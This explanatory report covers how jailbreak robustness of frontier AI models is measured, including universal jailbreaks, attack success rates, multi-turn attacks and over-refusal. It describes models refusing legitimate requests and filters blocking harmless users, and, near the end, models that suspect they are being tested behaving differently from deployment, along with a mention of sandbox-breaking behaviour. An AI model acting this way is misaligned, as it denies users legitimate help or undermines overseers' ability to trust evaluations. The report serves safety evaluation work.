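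Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* describes a similar approach in the company's commercial testing, which measures how much effort it takes to make a model break its developer's policy. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It also reports that Gray Swan sells software to block harmful responses and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

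### Average rates and universal attacks

FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks because an average success rate can hide them. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a reusable recipe for harmful projects that need many exchanges with a model, and contrasts it with a model saying something toxic once. If someone needs 20 different answers for such a project, they would make about 1,000 attempts on average using attacks that each succeed 2% of the time, but only about 25 using one attack that succeeds 80% of the time. Each refusal gives the developer a chance to notice.

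A low average doesn't rule out the second case. Suppose that 18 of 1,000 random attacks each succeed on 80% of the requests in a domain and the other 982 never succeed. The average ASR is 1.4%, lower than any single-turn rate in Cisco's study, yet an attacker has 18 attacks that each work on most requests in the domain. This is a strong objection to publishing only an average for a severe domain.

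Averages still show gradual change better than counts of universal jailbreaks do. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks, like the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the counts can't show whether the newer models are better or worse protected. Because the count includes only attacks that reach the threshold, a rise in an attack's success rate from 10% to 70% doesn't change it, while a fall from 76% to 74% lowers it by one.

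SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from one day to the next, and treats this as evidence that developers are modifying their safeguards. An average score is more useful when measured often, because testers can use it to track such changes, provided they allow for random variation.

Chance alone could trigger Cisco's proposed rule for new releases. Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if the success rate rises by more than 3 percentage points for any of three high-risk types of attack or three types of content. They chose 3 points because it exceeds the largest single-turn margin of error in their study, ±2.11. But that margin is for one model on all 2,006 prompts, whereas the rule compares two releases on much smaller groups of prompts. With 100 independent prompts per release and a true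 rate of 37.5% for both, the measured rate would rise by more than 3 points about a third of the time. Using the same prompts for both releases and comparing the results prompt by prompt would reduce these false alarms.

Averages also suit harms that a single answer can cause, such as a defamatory article, and they allow comparisons between categories, which is how MLCommons uses its resilience gap. In FAR.AI's data, the average success rates of the random and guided attacks ranked the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. These are only ten points from two models, but they suggest that averages from a low-effort random search can identify the domains where an expert attacker will do best before the expert starts work.

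A tester can calculate both the average and the number of attacks above any threshold from each attack's success rate in each domain. For severe domains, the best attack's success rate deserves more weight than the average. Testing that attack on new requests would check whether it ranked first among the 1,500 only by luck.

### Agreement and conflict between the tests

Cisco and FAR.AI both tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though in different versions, and both found Google's and xAI's models easier to jailbreak than the other two developers' models. In Cisco's multi-turn test, attacks succeeded more often against every Google and xAI model than against any Anthropic or OpenAI model. Two unrelated rankings of four developers would put the same pair at the bottom one time in six, so the agreement alone is modest evidence, but the size of the differences in both studies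 makes it more convincing.

The groups also agree that a model's settings affect how easily it can be jailbroken. Timm and colleagues ran most models at or near their highest reasoning level because they expected this to make the models harder to jailbreak, and the Grok result in Cisco's study supports that choice.

They disagree more about which attacks are worth testing. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that single-turn scores describe scenarios that attackers don't use. But FAR.AI's attacks were fixed prompts, sent in one message with at most a scripted follow-up, and hundreds of them got two leading models to answer harmful requests across entire domains. An attacker who can succeed that way doesn't need to adapt. Chang's point is much stronger for the models that withstood the fixed prompts.

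FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, while *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* recorded 620 harmful responses from it. These results are compatible because FAR.AI's leaderboard would not record isolated failures at the rate found in the red-team study. That study covered ten categories of harm and used adaptive attacks, which caused most of the failures. Even if each harmful response came from a different base prompt, attacks succeeded on less than 8% of the 7,826 base prompts.

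Rankings in biology are harder to reconcile because each test measures something different. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 was the strongest model on a test by the company LatchBio that scores models on both refusing disguised hazardous tasks and completing routine biological work. FAR.AI ranked the previous version, Grok 4.5, last overall, but found no universal biological jailbreaks for it.

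*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge such safeguards or compare them across models. Some of the disagreement would be easy to resolve. If Cisco ran its multi-turn attacks on FAR.AI's 360 requests, with the same judge and the same versions of the models, the results would show whether the models that resisted 1,500 fixed attacks also resist an attacker who adapts.

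## Developers' own tests and samples of real use

Developers can test unreleased versions of a model, switch off its filters and study what users have sent, which outside groups usually can't do. They publish many of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They also choose the prompts, set the criteria and decide whether to release the model, so readers need enough detail to check the results.

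### How three developers test their models

The table outlines testing at three developers, based on Anthropic's system cards, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* and an account by the newspaper Business Standard.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard tests** | Single messages and longer conversations, with harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests | Automated tests, including fixed sets of tasks that OpenAI tracks from model to model | Automated safety assessments |
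| **Human testing** | Expert red teams and outside testers | Red teams, expert reviews and outside researchers | Specialist red teams |
| **Subjects reported** | Safeguards, safety of AI agents, alignment and dangerous capabilities | Alignment failures such as bypassing restrictions or misleading users, among others | Content safety and advanced capabilities, assessed separately |

Developers with similar programmes can still publish success rates that aren't comparable. To compare two rates, a reader needs to know the number, source and languages of the prompts, the number of attempts allowed on each, the judge and its error rates, and the confidence intervals. The reader also needs results by hazard category, because two developers may include different mixes of harm.

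Readers also need to know whether the developer tested the model alone or the whole product with its filters. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while only vetted customers can use Mythos directly. The standard safety results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair are for Mythos, so they don't show how often a member of the public could get a harmful answer from Fable.

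Suppose a model alone answers 2% of harmful requests, and a filter blocks 90% of all harmful requests. If the filter works equally well on the requests that the model answers, the combined failure rate is 0.2%. If the filter misses all of those requests, the rate is still 2%. Measuring the actual rate requires testing the model and filter together.

A test of the whole product should also check any answer that replaces a blocked one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2's filters block a request, the user gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Claude Opus 5 for biology. If that answer is harmful, the test should count it as a failure, even though Fable's filter worked.

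A developer should also decide before a test what result would delay a release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the models' system card, thezvi asks what higher score would have led Anthropic to move the model into its next category of biological risk. That complaint is about tests of dangerous capabilities, but the same question applies to a jailbreak success rate.

### When almost every response is safe

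A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores hardly distinguish them. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a reported score of 99.78% on harmful requests sent as single messages, equivalent to about 22 unsafe responses per 10,000 requests.

On a test with 5,000 independent prompts, this score would mean 11 unsafe responses, and the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate would run from 0.12% to 0.39%. A newer model with five unsafe responses would score 99.90%. But if the two models were equally likely to fail and failed on different prompts, the 16 failures would split at least this unevenly about 21% of the time.

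A developer would need about 21,000 independent prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.22% to 0.11%. Detecting a tenfold rise, to 2.2%, would take only about 470. A saturated test is therefore still useful for detecting when a new model is much less safe, but it is poor at measuring further improvement.

The judge's false alarms can also lower the highest scores. They alone could account for 11 flagged responses in 5,000, which is the difference between 99.78% and 100%. The developer would have to check every flagged response by hand before treating that difference as real.

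The tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 already covered harmless requests, ambiguous requests and longer conversations. By February 2026, Anthropic considered some of its older measures close to saturation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 kept the standard tests and added experimental, harder versions of those for harmful and harmless requests. The section on longer conversations grew from about one page to seven.

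The harder harmless requests matter as much as the harder harmful ones. If a developer makes only the harmful prompts harder, a model can improve its score by becoming more cautious about everything, and the standard harmless prompts may be so easy that even an overcautious model answers them.

Tests with longer conversations can reveal differences between models that perform almost equally well on single messages. When Anthropic tested conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Claude Opus 4.1 in 56%. Scores in this range leave room to measure both improvement and decline.

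The results for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, show why a developer should also keep the older tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single messages than for Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. These changes could have cancelled out in an average over all the conversations.

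Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, but the difference was within the margin of error, so the test doesn't establish whether the newer model is worse or equally safe. A small test could easily miss a real decline.

### Refusals of legitimate requests

In April 2026 Anthropic described an election test with 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. A chatbot that refused every question about elections would never help anyone write false voting information, but it also couldn't tell voters when the polls close. It would get a perfect score on the harmful half of the test and zero on the legitimate half.

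Combining the scores for the two halves can hide whether a model is too cautious or too compliant. Suppose two models each handle 570 of the 600 prompts properly, for a score of 95%. One might refuse 30 legitimate requests, while the other helps with 30 harmful ones. A jailbreak report should therefore give the rate of wrong refusals beside the attack success rate (ASR), as Scale AI did with the benign counterparts in FORTRESS.

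The size of the test also limits what a perfect score can show. With no errors on 600 independent prompts, the upper end of the Wilson interval for the overall error rate is about 0.6%. For either the 300 harmful or the 300 legitimate prompts alone, it is about 1.3%.

An error rate of 1% or less can still be a serious problem when nearly all users are innocent. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes. A test with 300 legitimate prompts would have a 22% chance of producing no mistaken blocks.

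Developers sometimes deliberately accept more wrong refusals. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and warned that the filters would still block some harmless or borderline uses. Anthropic had reduced false alarms since the launch of Fable 5, but the filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A low ASR here may be partly due to extra caution, which only a test with legitimate requests can measure.

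Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite trade-off. Anthropic tested it as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, without the extra safeguards used in production. It helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often, so seeing only one of these results would mislead a reader about the model.

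Developers can also count how often their filters block real users. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of Anthropic's products. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

The fall in blocks alone can't confirm that claim. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the new filter blocks 450 of the same requests. If the new filter still catches all 100 harmful requests, wrong blocks fall from 900 to 350. If it misses 40 of them, wrong blocks fall to 390, but 40 harmful requests get through. To tell these cases apart, people would have to read samples of both the blocked and the unblocked requests, or attack both versions with the same prompts.

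Outside groups have started to score the two kinds of error together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common attacks. Buyers also need the separate rates, because a hospital and a children's website might weigh the two errors differently.

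### Anthropic's case against refusal rates and single prompts

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) explains how to design, run and report safety tests. Anthropic writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The guide defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. By that definition, a refusal counts as safe only if it reduces harm.

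A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail someone who needs support and directions to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the guide's statement that refusing to talk to someone in crisis "is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate questions but withhold operational details that would help someone cause harm.

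This is a strong argument against using one definition of success for every hazard, but a weaker one against refusal rates in general. Refusal is normally the right response to a request to write ransomware, and counting refusals is easier than judging whether an answer was supportive. A tester can count refusals for such requests and use expert-written criteria for the others.

Anthropic's other main concern is that people often obtain harmful information gradually. Business Standard describes an example from the guide in which a user plans a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people.

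The example shows how a single-prompt test could miss a danger, but not how often that happens. Cisco's attacks on Claude models succeeded more often in conversations (11.16% to 16.20%) than in single messages (2.19% to 3.64%), though the two tests also differed in ways other than length.

Anthropic recommends using a second AI model to play the user and reply to each of the tested model's answers. The conversation can then take a different course each time, whereas the next message in a fixed script may make no sense after an unexpected answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

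Under this rule, the failure rate rises with conversation length. If a model has an independent 1% chance of failing on each reply, it fails in 4.9% of conversations with five replies and 18.2% of those with twenty. A developer should report the number of replies and the point of the first failure. Otherwise, moving from five replies to twenty could make an unchanged model seem nearly four times as dangerous.

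The simulated user can also introduce error, since it may give up sooner than a real attacker or reveal its purpose too clearly. Elsewhere, Anthropic advises testers to explain how simulated users may differ from real ones and to check them against actual use. It also recommends averaging the scores from several runs of each test, but the results should include the number of scenarios with at least one failed run as well.

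Anthropic recommends comparing AI graders with human experts. An AI grader might rate a response as safe because it includes a warning, even though harmful instructions follow. Business Standard reports that in another Anthropic test, a model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time about the quality of AI safety research proposals. That figure is weak evidence about jailbreak graders, because judging a research proposal is very different from recognising a harmful answer.

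The guide also distinguishes observational tests, which measure how a model behaves, from causal tests, which measure whether a particular change altered that behaviour. To find out whether a new filter works, a developer should therefore send the same prompts to the same model with and without the filter. Comparing this year's filtered model with last year's unfiltered one would mix the effect of the filter with the effects of every other change.

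According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that results may change if testers reorder the answer options or replace multiple-choice questions with open ones. Anthropic asks developers to report statistical uncertainty and document the configuration so that others can reproduce the results.

Tests can cause harm because some run with the usual safeguards switched off. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection. These restrictions reduce the danger, but a test without internet access can't show how safely a model behaves online.

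### Test sets built from real conversations

Developers can build tests from users' conversations with their systems. These conversations contain spelling mistakes, half-explained requests and mixtures of subjects that a test writer might not think to include. Developers who sample the conversations at random can also estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use.

Many developers will be more interested in the conversations that went wrong. A set made only from those is useful for finding and fixing faults, but its failure rate doesn't describe ordinary use. It can also make an unchanged model look safer. Suppose each of 1,000 requests has a 10% chance of an unsafe response each time someone sends it. About 100 requests fail on the first day, and the developer makes them into a test. If the same model answers those 100 requests again, only about ten will fail, so it will seem 90% safer.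 The developer can avoid this error by running both the old and the new model on the finished test.

How a developer finds the conversations can also bias the result. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a developer may use an automated filter to pick out the harmful ones. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests, 800 plain and 200 disguised by a jailbreak, and the filter finds 95% of the plain requests but only 10% of the disguised ones. The resulting test has 760 plain requests and 20 disguised ones, so the disguised share falls from 20% to under 3%.

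If the system fails on 1% of plain requests and 30% of disguised ones, its failure rate on all 1,000 harmful requests is 6.8%, but its expected rate on the test is only 1.7%. Collecting more conversations with the same filter would not correct this underestimate, because the filter misses the kinds of request that cause most of the failures. The developer also needs to read a random sample of the conversations that the filter passed.

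Rare, skilled attackers are hard to find even in a perfect random sample. If they take part in one conversation in a million, a sample of 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one of theirs. Samples of real use are therefore a poor substitute for expert red teams for finding severe attacks that only a few people would attempt.

Privacy restricts these samples further. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplemented its tests with an exploratory analysis of an outside pilot whose participants had opted in. Asking for consent protects users, but someone planning a crime is unlikely to agree to have their conversations studied. Developers also can't simply publish private conversations, so outsiders struggle to check whether the prompts are harmful or the verdicts correct. Rewriting the conversations to remove personal details may also remove the unusual wording that made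 them worth testing.

An old conversation is hard to reuse with a new model, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model's answers. Anthropic has handled this by having a model take over a real conversation partway through, after an older model has written the earlier replies. On suicide and self-harm, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately in 73% of these tests, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.1. The method measures how well a model recovers from another model's replies, which may be harder than responding well from the beginning.

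Developers can also use samples of real use to check whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models did. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings tested.

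In a study of how models respond to warnings, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. One might expect the opposite, with models behaving better when they suspect a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. The study concerned alignment failures, and jailbreaks may differ, but it suggests that a test can rank models correctly even when its failure rates don't match those in real use.
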